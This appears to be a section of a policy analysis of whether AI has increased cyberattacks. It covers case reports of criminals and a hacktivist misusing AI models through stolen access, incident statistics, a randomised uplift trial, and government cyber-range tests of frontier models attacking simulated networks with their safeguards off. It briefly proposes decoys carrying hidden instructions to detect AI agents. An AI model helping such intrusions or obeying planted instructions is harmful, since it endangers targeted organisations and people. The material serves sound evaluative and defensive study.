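In May, Google reported a similar case in even less detail. A criminal group had a zero-day exploit that Google believes somebody developed with AI. The group planned to use it against many victims at once, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first. If Google is right, criminals had obtained something that used to belong mainly to states and rich gangs. But this depends heavily on Google's belief that somebody used AI, and criminals with enough money could already buy zero-days.

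### A lone hacktivist and a thief of AI access

Anthropic's September report also describes a campaign by a single French-speaking hacktivist, meaning someone who hacks for a political cause. In the spring of 2026, the hacktivist attacked European political parties, media, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. The whole campaign ran for a month on AI access stolen from other people.

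This one person broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. They took about 140,000 records, some containing people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. They also took a mailbox of 15,000 messages, data on party donors and members, and student applications that included data on minors. They tampered with one media outlet's website to collect information about thousands of readers' browsers, then looked for editorial staff among those readers.

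A hacktivist targeting a political movement used Claude to help develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, which millions of websites use. The exploit worked against at least four victims. The hacktivist also used AI to build a search engine that combined the newly stolen personal data with tens of millions of records from earlier leaks, and let anyone search by name for people linked to the movement.

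Without AI, a very skilled programmer might have managed parts of this alone over a much longer time. But finding a new flaw, running dozens of intrusions and building a large search service take different skills. Anthropic considers the combination one of its clearest examples of AI-assisted programming in an attack on privacy, and I agree. Capability uplift seems most likely in this case, because the attacker had no team and even stole the computing power. But we again know little about the hacktivist's skills, and I would change my mind if they turned out to be a professional security tester.

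The same report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who had stolen about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The criminal then attacked about 30 companies in the AI industry in four days, adapting one successful method slightly for each. The aim was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, and every attempt to reach it failed. Agents let an experienced criminal attack many more companies, which is throughput uplift, but didn't get the criminal past the strongest defenses.

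Both cases also show that even careful vetting of customers does not keep out an attacker who has stolen a customer's key. According to Anthropic, the thieves took these keys from customers and never got into its own systems.

### The European Commission and the UK benefits department

Attackers breached the European Commission in October 2026, and Martin writes that they "reportedly" used an AI hacking tool called Artex. Artex is one of several systems that direct AI agents through an attack. Testers originally built these systems to check clients' defences with their permission. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

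That is little evidence for judging uplift. We know the tool, but not who used it, how much a person helped it, or what they could have done without it. An intelligence agency might have got into the Commission without Artex, but a teenager probably couldn't have. The NCSC's general comments on such tools suggest throughput uplift, since it says that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, and that they work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run.

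The evidence is weaker still for the November attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, where AI involvement is only suspected. Investigators might suspect an AI agent when an attack is fast and involves many different attempts, but conventional scanning software produces the same pattern. Until someone publishes firmer evidence, the incident should not count as an AI attack in arguments for or against limits.

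### Which attacks show capability uplift

None of these cases proves beyond doubt that AI made the attackers more capable, because nobody observed the same attackers working without it. Some cases make it likely that AI did, while others give no reason to believe so.

| Attack | Best evidence on AI's role | Most likely uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Company logs, with no public traces to check | Throughput |
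| Russian-aligned campaign | Company logs; Microsoft saw part of the attack | Throughput |
| State groups in Google's September report | Company research and logs | Throughput |
| TeamPCP | Company research | Throughput |
| Binance | Victim's investigation | None shown for the attackers' own AI |
| Extortion of 17 organisations | Company logs | Throughput, perhaps capability |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Company logs | Throughput for the collective, perhaps capability for some members |
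| Chinese undergraduates | Company logs, with some facts about the people | Probably capability |
| Criminals' zero-day | Google's judgment | Perhaps capability, but stopped before mass use |
| Lone hacktivist | Company logs | Probably capability |
| Russian-speaking thief of AI access | Company logs | Throughput |
| European Commission | Press reports of the tool | Unknown |
| UK benefits department | Suspicion | Not established |

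AI helped the states in this list work faster and with less labour. The attackers it probably made more capable were students, a lone activist and perhaps some criminals, which is roughly what Hultquist expected.

Anthropic goes further and argues that AI now gives criminals and activists capabilities that only states used to have, so that the three differ more in intent than in sophistication. The NCSC thinks the agents it has seen give the typical attacker no new capability. They disagree partly because Anthropic picked its most striking cases, while the NCSC was describing ordinary attackers, who could already run a scanner and try old passwords. Both agree that the methods are mostly familiar. Anthropic writes that none of its cases depended on "some entirely novel technique", and even the hacktivist's WordPress flaw was a new example of a known kind of mistake.

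I think Anthropic goes too far when it puts a hacktivist and a Russian intelligence operation on the same level. The hacktivist got into a third of the targets, but these were political parties, media and their suppliers, which tend to be much easier to break into than an intelligence service. The Russian operators combined hotel networks, mobile phones and stolen email to follow particular people connected with Ukraine, and they had a government to tell them whom to follow and to use what they found. Still, AI has helped small groups do some of the things that states do, which is bad in itself.

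In all the cyber cases in its September report, Anthropic found attackers using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. Supporters of access controls can point to the strong safeguards on Mythos, but attackers may also have misused those models without being detected. Either way, the students and the hacktivist probably gained their new capabilities from existing models, which a limit on future training would not remove.

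## Whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more damaging

Finding out whether attacks in general have become more common or more harmful takes counts, not a handful of striking cases. Attempts, successful breaches and losses need to be counted separately, because they can rise at very different rates. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a month, breach 100 companies and cost each of them $50,000. AI agents then let them make 100,000 attempts a month, but the extra 90,000 yield only 10 more breaches, all at small shops that lose $5,000 each. Attempts have risen tenfold, breaches by 10 per cent and losses by 1 per cent.

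### From forecasts to sightings

In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. British intelligence analysts use that term for a chance of at least 95 per cent. In May 2025 the NCSC said that threats would "almost certainly" become more frequent and intense. It did not estimate the size of the increase in either case, or provide a count that would reveal it, so it is hard to establish whether the forecasts came true.

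The warnings became more urgent in June 2026. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, said that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months rather than years. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), AI was already making intrusions more efficient. But Martin reported that by late September, attacks had still not risen to match the record pace of software patches.

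That same month Jason Bilnoski, a senior official in the FBI's cyber division, told CyberScoop that he saw "an exponential increase in the use of AI" by states and criminals. Both observations could be correct, because the use of AI can grow while the total number of attacks stays the same. For example, criminals might carry out 1,000 attacks every month but go from using AI in 100 of them to using it in 400.

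On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, saw a real prospect of "an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" in the coming months, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). Three weeks later, his agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The forecast and the report are consistent if attackers had begun using AI much more often but the total number of incidents had not yet grown much.

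According to Martin, the NCSC attributed the rise to agent tools such as Artex, which criminals combine with cheap open-weight models or with closed models accessed through illegal resellers. They still exploited familiar weaknesses. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network. A foothold is a breach, but it may cause no damage if the defenders find it in time.

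American agencies soon reported much the same. In early December the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects US government networks, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI did not name the attackers or specify which American agencies they had targeted.

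These reports are fairly good evidence that automated attacks increased in the autumn, because the agencies respond to incidents themselves. They are weaker evidence of the size of the increase, because they use the words "marked" and "numerous" instead of giving counts. The British and American agencies also share intelligence, so their agreement is not fully independent.

Better detection could also raise the number of known AI attacks. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI's alert included 102 internet addresses and other signs of the Artex attack tool. Investigators with that list will recognise Artex in attacks they would previously have blamed on an ordinary script, so the number could rise in December even if attackers did nothing differently.

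### The forecast to 2028

NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, says AI is "unlikely" to change attackers' goals fundamentally but "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their attacks. The review also says a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware is highly likely to hit Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware is malicious software that locks victims' data until they pay.

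This forecast is easier to check than the one from 2024, but it sets a low bar. A single attack would fulfil it, and Britain's infrastructure already attracts many. The NCSC handled 200 incidents affecting that infrastructure and the organisations around it between January and May 2026, Computer Weekly reported, or about 40 a month. (That figure shows no trend by itself, since it comes with neither a count for the year before nor the share that involved AI.)

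Malware that uses AI is not necessarily more effective. Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, describes a Russian espionage program called LameHug that queried a language model while it ran. The security company CrowdStrike found that it was not meaningfully more effective than ordinary malware. If a ransomware gang used malware like this against a British power company, the NCSC's forecast would come true even if AI had made the attack no more effective.

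The agency has also made a forecast more relevant to the frequency of attacks. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that in June the agency judged that attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. Five months later, it described AI agents that were already searching organisations in several sectors for known weaknesses. This isn't quite what the agency had forecast, but it suggests that 2028 was a cautious date.

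In November, the NCSC published a separate assessment for the same period, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. The agency's assessments draw on classified intelligence as well as public sources, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning behind the probabilities.

### Japan's 830 reports

The most dramatic official numbers come from Japan, where companies must report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. The regulator published monthly counts of the reports that involved unauthorised access in the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a short note on recent trends:

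| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports with over 1 million people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

The rate in October was about nine times the rate in spring. The very large leaks increased as well, with more in 16 days than in the previous six months together. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of the website Nippon.com, compares the total of 2,094 since April with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year, and attributes many of the breaches to attackers with AI tools. The commission's own figures contain nothing about AI. Several other things could have raised them:

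- One attack can produce many reports. When thieves break into a company that handles data for others, both that company and its clients may report the same event.
- The commission dates each report by when it arrived. Some of October's reports may concern break-ins from the summer that companies had only just found.
- Companies must also report suspected leaks. If news of other attacks made them check their systems or report more cautiously, the count would rise without any more theft.
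- A few busy gangs, or a flaw in one popular product, could cause a sudden jump whether or not the attackers used AI.

Shared services are probably a large part of the explanation. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that attackers hit KARTE, a Japanese service that other businesses use to distribute information, on 13 November, and that the resulting breaches affected about 2,200 companies. If all of those companies filed reports, this one attack would produce more reports than the commission received in the previous six and a half months.

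Simple double reporting can't explain the jump. If two companies had reported every October break-in and only one had reported each spring break-in, there would still have been 415 break-ins in 16 days, or about 26 a day, more than four times the spring rate. Repeated reports of the same break-in could explain the whole jump only if the break-ins were at services with dozens or hundreds of clients each.

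A private count by the MM Research Institute supports this explanation. The institute recorded fewer than 10 breaches a month at cloud providers for businesses until the summer. The number surged from October and reached 52 in November, out of 237 breaches of all kinds that month. That monthly total is far below the commission's 830 reports in half a month, perhaps because the institute counts an attack on a provider only once.

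The harm is still real, since a customer is no better off when their address leaks through a supplier. The institute believes that attackers are deliberately targeting companies that hold many other companies' data. Agents may help attackers find such companies, but we can't tell from the figures whether agents did help. The commission's count also leaves out finance, telecoms and government bodies, so the true number of leaks is higher.

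### What "AI-linked" means

In October, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* covered a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries by Semperis, a cybersecurity firm. Of the surveyed victims, 84 per cent reported that criminals had used AI in ransomware attacks on them. The headline presents this figure as a share of attacks.

Suppose 100 victims each suffered five attacks, and 84 of them thought AI had played a part in one of the five. Then 84 per cent of victims would report AI involvement, but in only 84 of 500 attacks, or about 17 per cent. The victims were also poorly placed to judge whether AI was involved, since even forensic investigators often can't tell an AI agent from a script. Even if the victims were right, their answers would not measure how much AI had helped the attackers.

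CrowdStrike reported 89 per cent more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024. The phrase describes the attackers, so the count may include attacks they carried out without AI. If a gang carries out 100 attacks a year and starts using AI for five of them, the count could rise by 100. The figure therefore doesn't establish that AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled, as Palmer's article suggests. CrowdStrike also found that attackers used AI to improve existing methods, not to invent new ones.

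Both companies sell protection against such attacks, so neither has a commercial reason to choose a narrow definition. Their numbers may still be accurate.

Inc.'s *AI Is Changing How Cyber Attacks Happen* (2026) reports that attackers used AI to prepare attacks in 67 per cent of the cases in Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts. Because every case involved AI, the study can show what attackers do with a model, but not what share of all attacks involve one.

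The FBI confirmed that AI was involved in $632 million of the $8.6 billion that Americans lost to investment scams in 2025, or about 7 per cent. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the bureau thinks this may be too low, because many victims can't recognise AI when criminals use it on them. These losses came mostly from deceiving people, not from breaking into computers. The FBI's category for AI-related losses was also new, so there was no earlier year to compare it with.

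Total losses are a poor guide to trends because one theft can outweigh thousands of others. The Binance thieves took about ten times that $632 million, which would produce a huge rise in annual losses for 2026 even though nobody has shown that AI of their own helped them.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Defenders worry that attackers will use AI to turn news of a flaw into a working attack before anyone can install the patch. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, tested this concern. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. Security researchers found them with the help of AI, and word leaked before patches were ready. PHP's maintainers released emergency patches on 21 October.

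OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes suspicious requests to the security company's honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attacks. The first arrived about 16 hours before the patch. In roughly 48 hours, the honeypots recorded such requests from only nine internet addresses. The honeypots could not be broken into, so they gave no information about whether attacks succeeded.

The number of attempts then grew quickly. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that a research group in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries by the morning of 26 October. Attackers using 171 of those addresses had moved past probing and were sending code.

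Successes were much rarer. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 on a decoy he had set up to make the attack easy. There were no public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation. The security company Palo Alto Networks had linked the flaws to an attack on a European government agency on 23 October, but withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers got in.

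After five days, attackers had made tens of thousands of attempts, and the public evidence of success came from one unusually easy decoy. They had the tools and motivation. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said the whole industry had been "throwing their token budgets" at the flaws, meaning paying to run AI models on them. But when asked whether anyone was exploiting the flaws reliably and indiscriminately, he answered with a firm "No."

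However, the security company Trail of Bits said it had built an attack that worked on ordinary servers, and did not release it. In this case, expert defenders appear to have built a working attack before criminals did, although a criminal who had succeeded would have had good reason to keep it secret.

Attackers can still exploit a flaw after a patch is released, because many website owners take weeks to install it. Suppose the number of unpatched servers halves every week. If attackers need 14 days to build a reliable attack, a quarter of the servers are still vulnerable when they finish. If AI cuts that time to 3 days, about 74 per cent are, roughly three times as many. The PHP attackers apparently hadn't built a reliable attack after 5 days, but John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo expected many months of new attacks on the same flaws.

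The case therefore counts against the fear that any leaked flaw now leads to mass break-ins within days. It is weaker evidence about ordinary flaws, because few of them make headlines around the world or get governments to tell everyone to update at once. In early December, Irei was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had faced a real emergency or overreacted. If the alarm made people install the patches, a mild outcome does not prove that the alarm was unnecessary.

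Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reported that a small team of maintainers had known about the bug well before AI brought it to wide attention, so this was another old weakness that nobody had fixed. PHP2Shell also cannot explain Japan's jump in reports, because the Japanese count ended on 16 October, several days before the first known attempt to use it.

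### Data that would show AI caused a rise

A convincing study would follow the same organisations over time, count each break-in once and date it by when the attackers got in. It would also need to compare these attacks with a kind that AI helps little, because a change in reporting can raise the counts for both. Suppose monthly break-ins through internet-facing software, where AI agents help a lot, rise from 100 to 200, while monthly thefts of data by employees, where agents help little, rise from 100 to 110. Better reporting might then explain 10 of the 100 extra break-ins, and AI or something else would explain the other 90.

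One new flaw or one very active gang could still account for those 90. The case that AI contributed would be stronger if the same pattern appeared in several countries and across many products, or if break-ins fell after police shut down a reseller of stolen access to AI models.

Researchers could use decoy servers to measure attempted attacks by planting a hidden instruction that a language model will sometimes follow and an ordinary script will ignore. If they ran the same decoys every month, they could estimate whether AI agents were making a growing share of the attempts. The loss in a typical breach would be a more useful measure of damage than the total loss, because a single theft from an exchange would hardly affect the typical loss.

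Investigators would also have to record which model the attackers used before their findings could inform a decision about limiting training. If similar attackers got into 4 per cent of comparable targets with either a year-old open-weight model or the newest one, delaying the newest model would have prevented almost none of the rise in attacks, even if AI caused all of it. A delay could have prevented a good deal of the rise if the rate was 4 per cent with the older model and 12 per cent with the newest.

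## What trials with people and test networks show about uplift

Unlike case reports and incident counts, experiments can compare how people perform with and without AI. Researchers can give AI to one group, withhold it from another and set both the same hacking tasks. This takes many volunteers and several months, so testers often have a model attack a simulated network by itself instead, which takes days. The results of the two methods seem to contradict each other. People with AI did little better than people without it, while the newest models took over a well-protected test network on their own.

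### The RAND trial

Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, ran a randomised trial for AISI that tested how much AI helps people hack. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 participants with less than expert skill attempted three complete attack chains. The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half of the participants could use leading models of the time: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half had no AI.

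Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate among novices was 18 percentage points higher with AI. Among technical participants, some of whom had a background in security, it was 5 points higher. Most of the effects on completion were statistically insignificant, meaning differences this large could easily appear by chance even if AI made no difference.

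AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the models seemed to give people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, without making them much better at the later questions. This could matter more outside the trial, because participants had eight hours, whereas someone who gets past the first obstacle at home can keep practising for months. The researchers therefore advise companies to expect more persistent attackers and to keep fixing known flaws.

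Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not statistically significant either. They are also hard to interpret because they exclude everyone who failed. If ten novices would each finish in four hours without AI and one hour with it, AI makes them four times as fast. But if AI also helps ten weaker novices, who would otherwise fail, finish in five hours each, the average time with AI is three hours, and the measured speedup is only 1.3 times.

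### How large an effect the trial could detect

If novices and technical participants were equally numerous, dividing 157 people by skill and by access to AI would give about 40 in each group. That is too few to measure an 18-point difference reliably. The usual measure of chance variation in the difference between two completion rates is the standard error:

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

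Here p₁ and p₂ are the two completion rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. For illustration, let 30 per cent of novices finish without AI and 48 per cent finish with it:

√[(0.30 × 0.70)/40 + (0.48 × 0.52)/40] ≈ 0.107, or 10.7 percentage points

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from −3 to +39 percentage points. Even if AI did raise completion by 18 points, fewer than four in ten trials of this size would find a statistically significant difference. To raise that to eight in ten, RAND would have needed about 115 novices in each group, or 230 in all, which is more people than took part in the whole trial.

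A trial's power to detect a gain depends on how many novices finish without help. If only 5 per cent did, chance variation would be smaller, and about two in three trials would detect an 18-point gain. Under either assumption, a statistically insignificant result would be weak evidence that AI made no difference.

The evidence that novices gained more than technical participants is even weaker. The two groups' gains differed by 13 points, but the margin of error on that difference would be about 30 points if both estimates were as uncertain as the one in the first example.

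The harder chains provide firmer evidence because so few people finished them. If each of about 78 participants with AI had a 4 per cent chance of finishing a chain, the probability that all of them would fail is 0.96^78, or about 4 per cent. So if none of them had finished, the true completion rate would probably have been below 4 per cent. A few successes would raise that upper limit slightly. Either way, a 2025 chatbot was not enough to get most non-experts through a difficult attack in a day.

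### The effect of refusals

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40 per cent of those had to follow up three or more times. In a group of 78, that would be about 39 and 16 people respectively. Aguirre and colleagues report that the refusals made participants less efficient.

The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with working safeguards. The models might have helped more without refusals, but measuring the difference would have required a third group using unrestricted versions. The result is useful for judging what a novice could get from an ordinary account in 2025, but less useful for judging what someone could do with a stolen or open-weight model.

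### Other comparisons between people

In one large hacking competition, AI seemed to help skilled people more than beginners. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. The three-day contest had 36 challenges in nine technical fields. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports that, across all skill levels, teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks in the same time. The figure reached 4.1 among elite teams, while less skilled teams did worse with AI.

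This is the opposite of the pattern in RAND's trial. One possible reason is that experts, unlike beginners, can tell when an agent is wasting time on a bad idea. But neither article mentions random assignment. If the teams chose whether to use AI, the best-organised elite teams may have been the most likely to adopt it, and they might have won without it. RAND's trial was smaller but avoided that problem. Given both results, it is uncertain whether beginners or experts gained more from the AI of that period.

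A similar trial in biology also found little effect on whether people finished the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports on 153 novices who attempted laboratory tasks in the summer of 2025. The core tasks were completed by 5.2 per cent of those with AI and 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference well within what chance could produce.

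Biology and hacking have since become harder to compare. A novice in a laboratory has to handle the materials in person, however good the advice is, but nearly every step of hacking happens on a computer. A model with the right tools can therefore take over from the novice.

### The same challenges with newer agents

RAND then tested this in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the challenges from the trial to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in less than an hour each, and the total cost of model use was less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

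Anyone could use these models in April 2026, while public attention was on the restricted Mythos Preview. The challenges included some that nearly all the participants, including those with technical training, had failed a few months earlier. On these tasks, the newer agent apparently gave novices capability uplift, letting them do what novices with a 2025 chatbot could not.

How far this extends to real targets is less certain. Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that complete beginners can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. Beginners used to need ready-made attack code from someone more skilled, but an agent can now write it for them. The uplift is therefore greatest for publicly known flaws that have no published attack code.

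Two features of the test call for caution about its result. The researchers ran the agent themselves, so the test didn't include a real beginner, who might install the software wrongly or give up. Also, in at least one case a model used progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved it time and money. That would make the later attempt look easier than it was. Companies that only partly repair a system after a break-in face a similar risk, because the next attacker's agent may find and reuse what the first one left.

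### The Last Ones

The challenges in RAND's trial were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player has to break into a prepared target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is more demanding. It is a simulated network in which a person or model has to carry out a whole attack, planning many steps and recovering from mistakes. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. It has 32 steps and an attack route that AISI planted, and a human professional needs about 20 hours to complete it.

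In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulated attack. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, vulnerable company networks on its own once someone had given it access to them.

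A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts later that spring, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, although gentic.news had earlier reported 2 of 10.

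With only ten attempts, a score of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the newer version of Mythos Preview were no better than the first, a rise of three or more successes would still happen roughly one time in eight. So the exact scores matter less than the fact that two companies' models had completed an attack that no model could complete before. According to gentic.news, AISI also warned that this ability was emerging from general improvements in AI, which is a premise of the case for limiting training.

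A model's score also depends on how much inference compute the testers use. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step company network and a 7-step industrial one. Performance rose "log-linearly" with inference compute, so each doubling added about the same amount of progress. The researchers found no point at which extra compute stopped helping.

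### Zero Energy

AISI wanted a range that would remain difficult for longer, and spent five months building Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The aim was to see whether a model could find and use its own way through a professionally reviewed network with no planted route, according to the abstract of AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The security company SpecterOps helped to build the range and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

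Two of the three OpenAI models that AISI tested solved it the first time the institute used it:

| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row are much stronger evidence than 3 out of 10, since a model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would complete a run of twelve attempts without a failure only about once in 20 runs.

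Both Astra models also did what AISI called "original and experimental security research". They formed ideas about where the network might be weak, tested them, and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its test networks before. This matters for uplift because attackers can already download tools for known methods, but usually need skilled people to devise new ones.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test that AISI acknowledged. The most important is that the network had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders or responding to them. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well they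 could break in from outside, and AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

Zero Energy also differs from a real company in ways that don't make it clearly easier or harder to attack. It has no cloud systems and no real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing one range doesn't show the most a model can do.

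AISI had also switched off the safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so the results describe what someone could do after stealing the model or getting past all of its safeguards. An ordinary customer would get less help. OpenAI told The Guardian that it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter protections and requires extra vetting for people who want broader access for security work. AISI said the tests supported OpenAI's decision to place both Astra models in its highest category of cyber danger.

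The time and cost figures can also mislead. People spent five months building the network, not attacking it, so that time isn't comparable to the five hours of the fastest attempt, although some reports contrasted the two. A fair comparison requires a team of human experts to attack Zero Energy from the same starting point. If a good team would take two days, the model would mainly save a well-staffed intelligence agency time and money, but if most teams would fail, it would give almost everyone a new capability.

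The low price still matters, because a criminal with a list of similar companies could try each one once and ignore the failures. At the median cost of $168 per attempt, $10,000 would pay for about 60.

### The jump between models

Part of the jump from no successes to twelve out of twelve comes from the way a range works. A model has to get through every stage, so small improvements at each stage multiply. If an attack has ten stages and a model has a 75 per cent chance of getting through each, it completes the attack about 6 per cent of the time (0.75^10). At 98 per cent per stage, it succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. This is a simplification, because real agents can go back and try again, but it shows how steady improvement can look sudden.

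A second evaluator, Irregular, found a large but more gradual improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of tests on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 on medium ones and from 17 to 39 on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, "elite". On a separate test of attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 per cent.

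GPT-5.6 Sol was fairly capable, although it never completed Zero Energy. AISI thinks it might have done so with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Sol scored slightly higher on Irregular's hard challenges than on the easy ones, which suggests that the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Thesis9 describes Sol as OpenAI's cheaper line, so the comparison may partly reflect a difference between products as well as progress since July.

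Despite these reservations, both evaluators found that the newer model could do considerably more. The case for a limit requires that more capable models would help attackers more if attackers could use them freely, and these findings are good evidence for that condition. But GPT-6.2 Astra already exists, so a limit could hold back only the further gains from later models. Irregular's results leave some room for such gains.

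### The NCSC's response

The NCSC responded in a blog post on 1 December, the day AISI published its results. In it, Peter Haigh wrote that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the agency as calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", and summarises the advice to IT teams as exposing less to the internet and installing security updates within hours.

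That advice deals mostly with the first stage of an attack, which the models could largely skip because of the set-up error. This makes the advice more useful, because the test gives no reason to think that keeping attackers out has become hopeless, but does suggest that an attacker with such a model could do a lot after getting in. However, installing updates within hours would be a big change for the many organisations that take weeks, and updates can't fix a flaw that only the attacker's model has found.

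A week earlier, the NCSC had described attackers' agents as noisy and dependent on familiar weaknesses. Both statements can be true because the NCSC was describing what criminals were doing in the autumn with cheap or illegally resold models, while AISI had tested a leading model without its safeguards. The difference roughly indicates how much capability access controls and cost were still keeping from ordinary criminals.

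### Why people struggled and agents succeeded

The RAND trial measured whether access to a chatbot made a person more likely to succeed, while the range tests measured whether a model could succeed with no person involved. A model can be very good at hacking and still give a novice little help if the novice has to understand its advice, carry it out correctly and describe what went wrong.

The same arithmetic applies when a person has to carry out the model's advice. The model that gets through each of ten stages 98 per cent of the time has an 82 per cent chance of completing the attack on its own. If the person carries out its advice correctly 80 per cent of the time, the chance of getting through each stage falls to about 78 per cent, and the chance of completing the attack falls to about 9 per cent. Removing the person would raise the success rate ninefold without any improvement in the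 model.

The models had also improved. The trial's participants used models from 2025, while Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the two Astra models all came later. The participants had eight hours, while GPT-6 Astra usually needed more than 40 on Zero Energy. They also had to work around refusals, which AISI had switched off on Zero Energy.

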